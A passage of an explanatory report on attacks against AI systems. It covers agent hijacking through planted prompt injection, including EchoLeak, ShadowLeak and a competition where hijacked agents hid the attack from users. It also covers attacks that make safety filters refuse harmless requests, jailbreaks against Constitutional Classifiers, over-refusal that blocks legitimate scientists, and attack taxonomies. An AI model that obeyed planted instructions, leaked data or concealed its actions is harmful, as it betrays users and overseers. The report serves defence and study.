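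Newer models don't seem to resist the attack any better. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Some of this difference could be because Fable 5 generally reasons for longer, but the company pays for the tokens either way.

### How researchers test agent hijacking

Planted text can do more direct harm when the model is part of an agent that can send emails or run programs. In agent hijacking, the planted text makes the agent carry out a task for the attacker. *AgentDojo* (2024), from researchers at ETH Zurich, is a widely used environment for measuring how often such attacks succeed. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, and simulates a bank, a travel booking service, the messaging program Slack, and an office workspace with email and a calendar.

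Each test pairs a task from the user with one from the attacker. For example, the user might ask for a summary of unread emails, while one of the emails tells the agent to send the user's calendar to an outside address. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the planted text goes where an outsider could realistically put it, such as the body of an email. After the agent finishes, a program checks the state of the simulated world, for instance whether the calendar was sent. This is more reliable than asking another language model to judge. It also measures the attack separately from the user's task, since an agent can do both, either one or neither.

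In January 2025, CAISI published tests of an agent that used the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks for this model and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they weren't designed for. The 11% therefore understated the model's vulnerability to an attacker who had studied it.

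CAISI also tried five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to downloading and running a malicious program. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The average reached only 80% because some attacks were much less likely to work than others, even when repeated.

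The most elaborate of the five tasks combines the two purposes. The agent has to email the user's five largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. This is a steering attack because the agent does what the attacker wants, but the user also loses access to the files.

### Hijacking rates in 2026

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 11 models whose weights are public. The company adapted AgentDojo to its own agent software, so the rates aren't comparable with those from the original. The table shows six of the models.

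| Model | Attacker's task done | User's task done, no attack | User's task done, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 91.8% | 88.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 93.8% | 90.9% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 85.6% | 67.5% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 83.5% | 51.2% |

All 11 models completed fewer of the users' tasks when planted text was present, including those that almost never obeyed it. A failed steering attack can apparently still disrupt the agent a little, perhaps because the agent stops when it sees something suspicious. Chance could explain some of the drops of two or three percentage points. Inkling 1T's completion rate fell by 32 points, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt this agent could use the same text.

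A success rate near zero for attacks may mean only that the model could already resist the ones tested. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models, most of them released in 2025. To succeed, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final message to the user. The participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. They hijacked every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

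Even at the lowest of these rates, 0.5%, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The participants had some advantages over a real attacker, because they could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. But the rates also include their early, unsuccessful experiments, which lowers them. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. One template, which told the model that it was in a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios with small changes.

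In one scenario, the planted text makes an agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The focused attack on SpamBayes had much the same aim, but the attacker had to train the filter with many emails and wait, whereas this attack needs only one email.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that in separate tests, DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading US ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did much better in Reflection AI's tests, though it is not yet known how it would do against attacks designed for it.

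*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of attack. It planted instructions in documents that models used to write compliance records. On GPT-4o, an older model, attempts to break the record's format succeeded 46% of the time and attempts to leak data 40%. On Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 1% and 2%. Sonnet 5's average across all types of attack was 10.7%, so at least one other type must have worked much more often. On GPT-4o, the most successful type was falsifying the record's contents, which worked every time.

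The other study, *SIR* (2026), attacked agents that operate a computer through its screen. Attacks meant to disrupt a service succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, while data theft succeeded in 10% to 20%. There were only two to four disruption cases, so the disruption percentages mean little by themselves, but deleting files and tampering with them also worked more often than data theft on all three models. Stealing data may be harder because the agent has to both find the right information and send it to the right place.

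### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

The security company Aim Security found that indirect prompt injection worked on a product many companies use, Microsoft 365 Copilot. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper named after the flaw, calls it the first real-world case in a working product that needed no click from the victim. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the attack combined four things:

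- An outsider could send an employee an email.
- Copilot could retrieve that email as well as the organisation's internal documents.
- The model followed instructions in the text it retrieved.
- Copilot's output could trigger a request to an outside address, with the internal data encoded in it.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and reported no known use of it against customers.

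A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and leak it by including it in a web address that the agent then visited. This flaw was also fixed in 2025, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it against real victims.

Both cases are demonstrated flaws with no known harm, but the lack of reported victims is fairly weak evidence that no one was harmed. ShadowLeak's request came from the service's own servers, so it might not appear in the records of the user's browser or the company's network. The competition also showed that agents can carry out an attacker's task and then give the user a normal-looking report.

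### Training the model or limiting the agent

A rough formula helps to compare the defences:

expected harm = n × p × H

Here n is the number of times an agent reads planted text, p is the probability that it obeys, and H is the harm when it does. Developers can try to lower p by training the model, or lower H by limiting what the agent can do.

Vassilev and colleagues describe training a model to give the developer's instructions priority over text from a web page. This can help against both kinds of attack, because an instruction not to search is as easy to recognise as an instruction to forward an email. If the chance that a planted email hijacks the assistant falls from 10% to 0.5%, a thousand such emails lead to about five hijackings instead of 100. But attackers can look for wording that the training didn't cover, as CAISI did.

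Training is probably less useful against OverThink, where the planted problem seems to be part of the material the user asked about. Kumar and colleagues tried three programs that check text for attacks, and none flagged the planted problems. More generally, Greshake and colleagues warn that a simple checking model may be unable to interpret encoded instructions, while a more capable one may follow them itself.

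Developers can instead assume that planted text will sometimes deceive the model, and design the agent to limit the damage. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from determining which actions they take. For example, a developer could use two models to arrange a meeting from an email. The first reads the email but has no tools and can return only a date and a time. The second can edit the calendar but never receives the email. Planted text could still make the first model return the wrong date, but it couldn't make the second send out the user's files.

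Blocking requests to unknown addresses would similarly have stopped the last step of EchoLeak, whatever the model had read. In the formula, H for data theft by that route falls to zero, so p no longer matters. Such a block also prevents the agent from visiting new websites or writing to new people, which some users want it to do. A developer can let the user approve such actions one by one, but this works only if the user reads each request carefully.

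These limits address attacks that steer an assistant's actions. They don't stop an assistant from giving its user a false summary, because it must be able to write summaries. They also do little against disruption, since a model without tools can still use thousands of tokens on a planted problem or return an empty answer.

Defending against disruption requires limits on computation. Kumar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, setting the amount of reasoning from the user's question alone, before the system reads any documents, so that planted text can't influence it. Like other limits on computation, this could also cut off honest requests, such as a simple question about a complicated document.

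When the problem was closely tied to the subject of the page, filtering the page with another model removed the slowdown but cut accuracy from 60% to 30%, probably because the filter removed information needed to answer the question. Having a model paraphrase the page reduced the slowdown to 1.5 times, with an accuracy of 40%. Both defences harmed the answers more than the attack usually does.

An assistant could also drop any page that looks suspicious and answer from the others. This protects the user from delays and planted commands, but gives attackers another way to steer the assistant. Someone could post a comment that looks like an attack on a competitor's product page, and the assistant would leave that product out of its answer.

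## Safety filters: blocking legitimate users and letting forbidden requests through

Many companies that offer a language model run a second, usually smaller model to check requests, answers or both. This safety filter is a classifier, like SpamBayes or the malware scanner, and it can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). An attacker who wants to disrupt the service tries to cause false positives on other people's requests, while one who wants a forbidden answer tries to cause a false negative on their own.

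### What a stricter threshold costs

A filter typically gives each request a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If the filter blocks 1% of the legitimate requests and misses 5% of the harmful ones, it blocks 9,990 legitimate requests and lets 50 harmful ones through. It also blocks 950 harmful requests, so only about 9% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

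The effect of moving the threshold depends on how much the scores of the two groups overlap. As an illustration, assume that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that legitimate requests score 0 on average. The error rates above then require a threshold of 2.33 and an average score of 3.97 for harmful requests. If t is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution,

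share of legitimate requests blocked = 1 − Φ(t)

share of harmful requests missed = Φ(t − 3.97)

| Threshold | Legitimate requests blocked | Harmful requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 999 (0.1%) | 189 (18.9%) |
| 2.33 | 9,990 (1%) | 50 (5%) |
| 1.64 | 49,950 (5%) | 10 (1%) |
| 1.28 | 99,900 (10%) | 4 (0.4%) |

Lowering the threshold from 3.09 to 2.33 stops 139 more harmful requests and blocks about 65 more legitimate requests for each harmful one stopped. Lowering it again to 1.64 stops only 40 more harmful requests and blocks 999 more legitimate ones for each. The second change is worthwhile only if answering one harmful request does at least as much damage as refusing about a thousand legitimate ones. A company may well believe this about requests involving weapons, but probably not about requests for rude jokes.

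Suppose an attacker adds text to some users' requests, raising each request's score by 2. The filter then blocks 37% of those users' legitimate requests instead of 1%. The company could undo this by raising the threshold by 2, but the filter would then miss 64% of harmful requests that don't contain the added text. An attacker who can lower the score of their own harmful request by 2 has the same 64% chance of getting it through at the original threshold.

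### Making a filter reject harmless requests

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied attacks that cause wrongful refusals. Many programs put whatever the user types into a template, a fixed piece of text that goes to the model with every request. An attacker who alters the template can affect all of that user's requests. Let f be 1 if the filter rejects a request and 0 if it accepts it, u the user's text, m the template and m′ the altered template. For every harmless u, the attacker wants

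f(u + m) = 0 and f(u + m′) = 1

The researchers considered four kinds of access. In two, the attacker can alter the template. The attacker knows the filter's weights in one of these cases and can only send the filter queries in the other. In the third, the attacker can poison the data used to fine-tune the model. The fourth combines poisoned fine-tuning with a trigger in the template. An attacker might change the template by exploiting a flaw in the user's software or by persuading the user to copy a template from a website.

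The attacker also wants the added text to be short and look harmless, so that someone reading the template won't notice it. The search therefore penalised length and any resemblance to an openly harmful request. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each model rejected after the text was added, when the attacker could use any words. Llama Guard is a series of separate filter models, while Vicuna and the GPT models are chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests themselves.

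| Model | Access | Text at the end | Text at the start | Text at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Weights | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Weights | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Weights | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna | Weights | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
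| GPT-4o | Queries only | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

The added text was usually 10 to 60 characters long. Even when it could contain only English words, 30 characters were enough to make Llama Guard 3 block 97.4% of harmless requests. The attack worked best on short requests, perhaps because the added text made up more of the filter's input.

Each new version of Llama Guard was easier to disrupt than the last. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its developers had paid too little attention to this kind of error. They suggest that GPT-4o resists the attack because it reasons about the request, but they did not test this, and GPT-4o, unlike o1, doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. Text optimised on Llama Guard 3 made Llama Guard 2 block 65.8% of requests but made GPT-4o block only 0.7%, so an attacker needs to know roughly which filter a service uses.

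Poisoned fine-tuning affected GPT-3.5 much more than GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on ten examples of a harmless request followed by a refusal, GPT-3.5 rejected 57.4% of harmless requests and GPT-4o rejected 2.3%. With 20 examples and an ordinary-looking sentence as a trigger, the rates were 77.8% and 12.5%.

In tests, two existing defences still left the version of the attack that uses the weights with a success rate of at least 40%. One defence randomly changes parts of the request to try to break the attacker's text, and the other adds text designed to counteract it. Even when nobody was attacking, a filter with either defence caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. In the example above, that would mean blocking over 99,900 legitimate requests and letting through over 700 harmful ones, so the defences could do more harm than the attack.

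A simpler remedy is to read the template and remove the added text. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking by hand when many requests fail. The attack is less worrying when it requires rewriting files on a user's computer, because someone who can do that could also do worse things than cause refusals. It is more worrying when the model reads documents from strangers, because the attacker can put the text in a document.

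A single string of text could make Claude refuse legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers the string so that they could test how their software handled refusals. Frichette pointed out in an article on Hacking the Cloud that the string could also arrive in a retrieved document, a tool's output or a shared chat. If the string stayed in the conversation's history, every later request failed too. *Blocking Claude*, by aphyr, described how a website owner used the string. Claude ended conversations in which it read a page containing it, although the string had to be in a particular part of the page.

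An attacker can slow a filter down instead of making it refuse. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes text that makes an agent's filter reason for much longer, and the agent can't act until the filter finishes.

### Keeping forbidden answers from getting through

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its owner has forbidden. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden questions in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe filters they developed at Anthropic to stop universal jailbreaks that seek information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution, and had a language model generate examples from it to train the filters. One filter checks the request, and another scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway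 through.

About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break the prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. None found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. At that rate, the service in the example would turn away roughly 440,000 legitimate requests, more than most attackers trying to disrupt it could block.

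For the next version, the researchers set limits on wrongful refusals and looked for the best filter within them. If t₁ and t₂ are the thresholds for requests and answers, the problem is:

choose t₁ and t₂ to maximise the share of jailbreaks blocked, while keeping wrongful refusals within fixed limits

The limits were a 0.5 percentage point increase on one set of real conversations with several turns, and 5% on two harder sets. This version covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and it required 23.7% more computation.

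On ordinary traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article about the same work, says the increase was not statistically significant. But the filters wrongly blocked 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test and 26% from a much harder one, so chemists with advanced questions would have been wrongly blocked most often. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes.

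Sharma and colleagues also used a simple model to estimate what partial answers are worth to an attacker. Suppose a project has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and an unprotected model gives the attacker a 95% chance at each. With the prototype, they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer, which again gives 95%, and a 40% chance of a partial one, which gives 50%. The chance of success at each step is then

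0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

If each step of a 50-step project has a 95% chance of success, the whole project has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰). At 77% per step, that falls to about 0.0002% (0.77⁵⁰). A filter that often lets something through could therefore prevent most long projects. The researchers call this an illustration, since real attackers can ask again after a mistake and the steps aren't independent.

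In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try for a week to get past a version of its safety filters for chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one of the eight levels spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak. Participants had feedback from an automatic grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have, and Anthropic didn't change the filters during the week.

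### Cheaper filters and fewer refusals

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared the earlier design with three newer ones. The exchange filter reads each answer together with the request, since some answers look harmless on their own. The two-stage filter checks everything with a small model and passes only the most suspicious traffic, about 10%, to a larger one. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model has already computed. The probe adds almost no computation and passes on about 5.5% of the traffic.

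In the next table, a serious jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
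| Two-stage filter | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The gain in security is less certain, because there were so few serious jailbreaks. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests of the two designs also used different models and different reward schemes for participants.

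Anthropic says wrongful refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from the small sample in the 2025 study. The drop is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for the earlier design.

Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in over 1,700 hours. Participants in the reward programme had also found none for the two-stage filter, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The result for the final system may therefore partly reflect who tested it.

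Refusals became a problem again in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Instead of refusing a suspicious request, the service passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This makes each false positive less harmful, so a company can set a stricter threshold. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic expected requests to be passed on in fewer than 5% of sessions, but users reported many false positives, and an immunologist said that standard cancer terminology had set off the filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also set them off, though the model answered it normally a few days later. These individual complaints don't show how often the filters were wrong.

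### Whether misuse enablement is steering

A successful jailbreak fits the earlier formula for steering. T is the set of the attacker's own forbidden requests, the chosen output is a useful answer, and the system handles other users' requests as before. If we consider only the filter, the attack is the same as getting a malicious file past a scanner, because the attacker wants the filter to label something harmful as "harmless".

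But an attacker who gets past the filters doesn't always get the model's full ability. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with two ways of getting past the earlier filters. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other.

After a jailbreak, the person who reads the answer is usually the attacker, rather than a victim as in most of the other cases, and the answer may be correct. It still seems right to call this steering if steering is defined by what the attacker gets the system to do rather than by whether a user is deceived.

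When a false positive blocks a chemist's harmless question, the chemist may reword it until it gets through. This fits NIST's description of misuse enablement, because the chemist has deliberately got round a restriction, but the owner never meant to forbid the question. Calling this an attack seems wrong, even though the filter's records could look much like those of a real attack.

Disruption could also help someone who wants forbidden answers. If an attacker caused enough wrongful refusals, the company might raise the threshold or switch the filter off, much as the dictionary attack was meant to make people stop using SpamBayes. None of these studies tested whether a company would do so. A company that noticed the cause could remove the added text and leave the threshold unchanged.

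## How published taxonomies classify the same attacks

Two years before the experiments on SpamBayes, researchers were separating attacks that make a learning system useless from attacks that get something past it. Later taxonomies, or classification schemes, added categories such as theft of information and misuse. These schemes classify the simplest cases the same way, but one scheme may treat an attack as a violation of availability while another treats it as a violation of integrity, and some attacks don't clearly fit any category.

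### Three questions about an attack

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, used the example of an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic and labels each event "normal" or "intrusion". They reserve the word "attack" for an action against the detector, and call an action against the computers it protects an intrusion. They then ask three questions about each attack:

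- Influence: does the attacker change the training? A causative attack does this through the training data. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and may, for example, probe the finished detector.
- Security violation: what goes wrong? In an integrity attack, the detector labels intrusions as normal. In an availability attack, it makes so many errors of both kinds that it becomes effectively unusable.
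- Specificity: how many inputs does the attacker care about? This runs from targeted attacks on one or a few inputs to indiscriminate attacks on a very general class.

The table gives the attacker's goal in each of the four kinds of causative attack.

| Scope | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Get a specific intrusion through | Make the system unusable for one person or service |
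| Indiscriminate | Get at least one intrusion through | Make the whole detector unusable |

Scope and purpose are therefore separate questions. Suppose the detector checks 10,000 connections a day, of which 500 are intrusions and 100 are legitimate connections from one customer. An attacker who steers the detector into labelling every intrusion "normal" causes 500 errors. Another attacker, who disrupts the detector by making its answers random for that customer's connections, causes about 50. In the notation used earlier, scope is the size of the set T, while purpose depends on what the attacker wants to happen to the inputs in T.

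*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) keeps the three questions and adds privacy violations, in which the attacker obtains confidential information from the learner. It classifies both attacks on SpamBayes as causative availability attacks. The dictionary attack is indiscriminate and the focused attack is targeted, so in this scheme they differ in scope but not in purpose.

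As discussed earlier, the focused attack seems better described as steering, because the attacker chooses both the email and its label. Huang and colleagues instead classify attacks by the direction of the error, so they count the blocking of a legitimate email as a loss of availability.

Their definition of availability also changes slightly within a page. They first describe an availability attack as one that causes many errors of both kinds, then as one that makes the filter block harmless inputs. A detector that missed nearly every intrusion but never blocked a legitimate connection might count as unusable under the first wording but wouldn't fit the second.

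Both versions are about classification errors, so neither covers a model that gives correct answers very slowly. They also assume a detector with two labels, so they don't fit a road sign model that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign. That error is neither a missed intrusion nor the blocking of something harmless.

### The worm-signature attacks

In the NIST guide, Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues attacked Polygraph, a system that learns to recognise computer worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another). Polygraph searches suspicious network traffic for content that stays the same from copy to copy, and uses it as a signature for the worm. Perdisci and colleagues generated suspicious traffic with fake constant content, so Polygraph learned to look for the wrong content. Vassilev and colleagues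 classify this as an availability attack that degrades the whole model.

Huang and colleagues classify related attacks differently depending on the result. Newsome and colleagues attacked two parts of Polygraph. In one attack, they added irrelevant features to worm samples, and the filter then blocked harmless traffic with the same features, which is an availability violation. In the other, they sent irrelevant features along with the worm until Polygraph included them in its signature. The attacker could then leave those features out so that the worm no longer matched, which is an integrity violation.

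In Chung and Mok's attack on a similar system, Autograph, an attacking computer first scanned the network so that Autograph would classify it as infected and analyze its traffic. The computer then sent packets that imitated legitimate traffic to a particular resource. Autograph learned a rule from these packets and blocked real users from the resource.

All these attackers had much the same access. They could send suspicious traffic to a system that learned from it, and use this to block harmless traffic or get a worm through. Perdisci's attack is harder to classify than the others. If Polygraph ends up without any useful signatures, it no longer works as a learning system, but the practical benefit to the attacker may be that worms get through.

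### How the NIST guide arranges attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions: whether the system is predictive or generative, at what stage the attack happens, which property the attacker wants to violate, what access the attacker has, and how much the attacker knows. The same five dimensions apply whether the data is images, text or sound.

For example, a sponge example sent to an online image classifier is an attack on a predictive system during deployment. The attacker's objective is an availability breakdown, and they need query access but may know nothing about the model. The translation models in the sponge experiments are harder to classify because they also generate text, although the guide puts energy-latency attacks in its predictive section and mentions language tasks there.

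This scheme is much more detailed than the 2006 one, but it has no separate dimension for scope. For poisoning, the guide largely merges scope with purpose, treating general damage as a matter of availability and narrow damage as a matter of integrity. That leaves little room for targeted availability attacks, although the guide describes at least one attack that seems to be one. In the Dropout Attack, a supplier manipulates the randomness in training so that the model is less accurate on classes the supplier chooses.

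The guide defines availability attacks more broadly for indirect prompt injection, where they can make the whole model unusable or block one capability, such as search.

The 2025 edition also gives each type of attack a code and lists the codes in an index. In the slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) says this should make precise references easier and help companies build products that check compliance. Vassilev sums up adversaries' aims in four verbs: disrupt, evade, compromise and misuse.

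### Eight attacks in three schemes

The next table classifies eight of the attacks from the earlier cases. Huang and colleagues classified the dictionary attack, and Vassilev and colleagues classified it along with BadNets, energy-latency attacks and agent hijacking. The other placements are this report's inferences from each scheme's definitions, so they are open to argument.

| Attack | Scheme of 2006 and 2011 | NIST guide | Two purposes |
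|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary spam | Causative, availability, indiscriminate | Availability, data poisoning | Disruptive |
| BadNets, stop signs with a sticker | Causative, integrity, targeted | Integrity, backdoor poisoning | Steering |
| Gibberish after a trigger | Causative, availability, targeted | Availability by effect, integrity by technique | Disruptive, with a steering method |
| Bit flips that destroy accuracy | Availability, indiscriminate, but neither causative nor exploratory | Availability, perhaps model poisoning | Disruptive |
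| Sponge examples | Exploratory, but no violation fits | Availability, energy-latency | Disruptive |
| Reprogramming | Exploratory, but no violation fits | Integrity by definition, but no entry of its own | Steering |
| Agent hijacking | Exploratory, integrity, targeted | Integrity, indirect prompt injection | Steering |
| Induced refusals | Exploratory, availability, scope varies | Availability, prompt injection | Disruptive |

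The taxonomies agree on how to classify dictionary spam and BadNets, the attacks that best fit their categories. Both attacks poison the training set, dictionary spam to make a classifier unreliable and BadNets to make it give a chosen answer to certain inputs.

Triggered gibberish is harder to classify because its scope is narrow but its result is disruptive. It fits the 2006 description of making a system unusable for one person or service fairly well. In the NIST guide, an attacker who keeps people from getting usable answers causes an availability breakdown. But the guide also mentions degenerate output after a trigger as a possible result of targeted poisoning, and its index lists targeted and backdoor poisoning under integrity but not availability. The classification therefore depends on whether one starts from the attacker's objective or the technique.

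Bit flips don't fit the older scheme's first question, because the attacker changes the model itself, but after training and without touching the training data. The NIST guide defines model poisoning broadly enough to include direct changes to a trained model, but it also calls poisoning a training-stage attack. It leaves attacks on the underlying computer platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, which could also exclude Rowhammer. The guide does mention Rowhammer in its section on privacy, as a way to extract a model.

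Reprogramming is hard to classify for the opposite reason. The attacker clearly wants the model to do a task for them, but it's unclear what the attack violates, since other users get correct answers and nobody's data leaks. NIST's definition of integrity seems the closest match, because the model fails at its intended task and produces output that serves the attacker. Misuse enablement seems a more natural fit, but the guide applies it only to generative systems whose owners have imposed technical restrictions.

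How to classify an agent hijacking depends on what the planted instructions tell the agent to do. Running a malicious program violates integrity, while sending out a user's calendar also compromises privacy. The guide describes one such attack as a blend of the two. For induced refusals, the uncertainty is about how the attacker reaches the model. Text in a web page that makes an assistant refuse is indirect prompt injection, but an attacker who alters a user's prompt template has a kind of access that the guide doesn't list separately.

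### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS is organised as a matrix with the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. Each column is a tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate goal at one point in an operation, and lists techniques for achieving it. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that traditional cybersecurity models do not fully capture the new ways attackers can get in through AI.

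*MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an unofficial guide to the ATLAS matrix, lists model degradation, misclassification and denial of service as examples of the tactic called Impact. Dictionary spam, sponge examples and a stop sign misread because of a sticker could therefore all appear under that tactic. The guide lists model stealing and the extraction of training data under another one. On this description, ATLAS has separate tactics for taking information from a system and for affecting what it does, but Impact covers both stopping a system from working and making it work for the attacker.

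An attacker who hijacks an agent might publish a poisoned tool, wait for the agent to use it, and then get the agent to run a command. ATLAS can record each of these steps. Someone planning a defence may find their order more useful than a single label such as "steering", which describes only what the attacker wants from the agent.

The matrix has changed quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a page by the security company Vectra AI, gives 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.1.0 from November 2025, and mentions another release in February 2026. The February additions include publishing a poisoned agent tool and escaping from an agent's isolated environment to the host computer, according to another unofficial page, also called *MITRE ATLAS*. By its own account, that page takes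 its version numbers and counts mainly from Vectra AI rather than from MITRE's changelog. The May 2026 post by Cunningham and Dotter announced more techniques and case studies, so the 2025 counts are out of date.

ATLAS also records how mature each technique is, meaning how much evidence there is of its use. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research. This is useful because a company can't judge from the attacker's purpose or type of access whether to expect an attack outside a laboratory. Adversarial reprogramming and agent hijacking are both steering attacks, but a company that runs an email assistant has much more reason to worry about hijacking.

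OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software security risks, publishes guidance on language models and agents. Its ten-category list for agents is meant for people who build and secure them, so it classifies risks to address rather than attackers' purposes to infer. The unofficial page that warns about Vectra AI's counts reports that a mapping between ATLAS and this list now covers all ten categories. The mapping helps a company move from one scheme to the other, but the two may still draw different boundaries. Vassilev's slides also mention collaboration between NIST and OWASP on agent security.

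### Separate circles and repeated entries

The NIST guide draws each of the attacker's objectives as a separate circle, surrounded by the kinds of access an attacker can use to achieve it. But the availability and integrity circles both include clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker can't choose the labels of the poisoned examples, and model poisoning.

The circles represent different objectives, and the entries around them are techniques. One technique can serve several objectives, so this is less contradictory than it looks. Vassilev and colleagues give this explanation for the repeated entries in their diagram of attacks on generative systems.

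Their account of federated learning shows why the repetition makes sense. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send their changes to a central server, which combines them. An attacker who controls some of the participants can send changes that reduce the model's accuracy for everyone or add a backdoor. Reducing accuracy for everyone usually requires control of a large percentage of the participants. Most backdoors fade if the attacker's participants stop taking part regularly, though placing a backdoor in the parameters that the model uses least can make it last longer.

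The codes in the index are less consistent. Model poisoning has separate codes under availability (011) and integrity (026), so a reader can tell the two purposes apart, but clean-label poisoning has the same code (012) under both. Supply chain attacks have a top-level heading alongside the attacker's objectives, although a supply chain is a route into a system, not an objective.

Other index entries don't match the text. Under privacy, the index lists "Training Data Attacks" (037), but the passage with that code discusses poisoning in general. Under misuse, it lists only prompt injection, although the text also describes poisoning training data to create a universal jailbreak and fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals, both of which let people get around the owner's restrictions.

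In June 2025, NIST announced on the guide's web page that page x of the guide contains an error, but didn't say what the error is. It referred readers to a list of possible updates. Page x holds the index of attacks on predictive systems and the start of the index for generative systems.

The index on page x has at least one omission. The text gives the code 016 to availability attacks by indirect prompt injection and 017 to time-consuming background tasks, but neither code is in the index, where both belong under availability for generative systems. This may or may not be the error that NIST means. It could matter to anyone who builds software from the index, because the software would have no entry for these attacks. NIST plans annual updates, but the 2025 edition followed one from 2023 and still seems to be the latest.

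### The industrial detector

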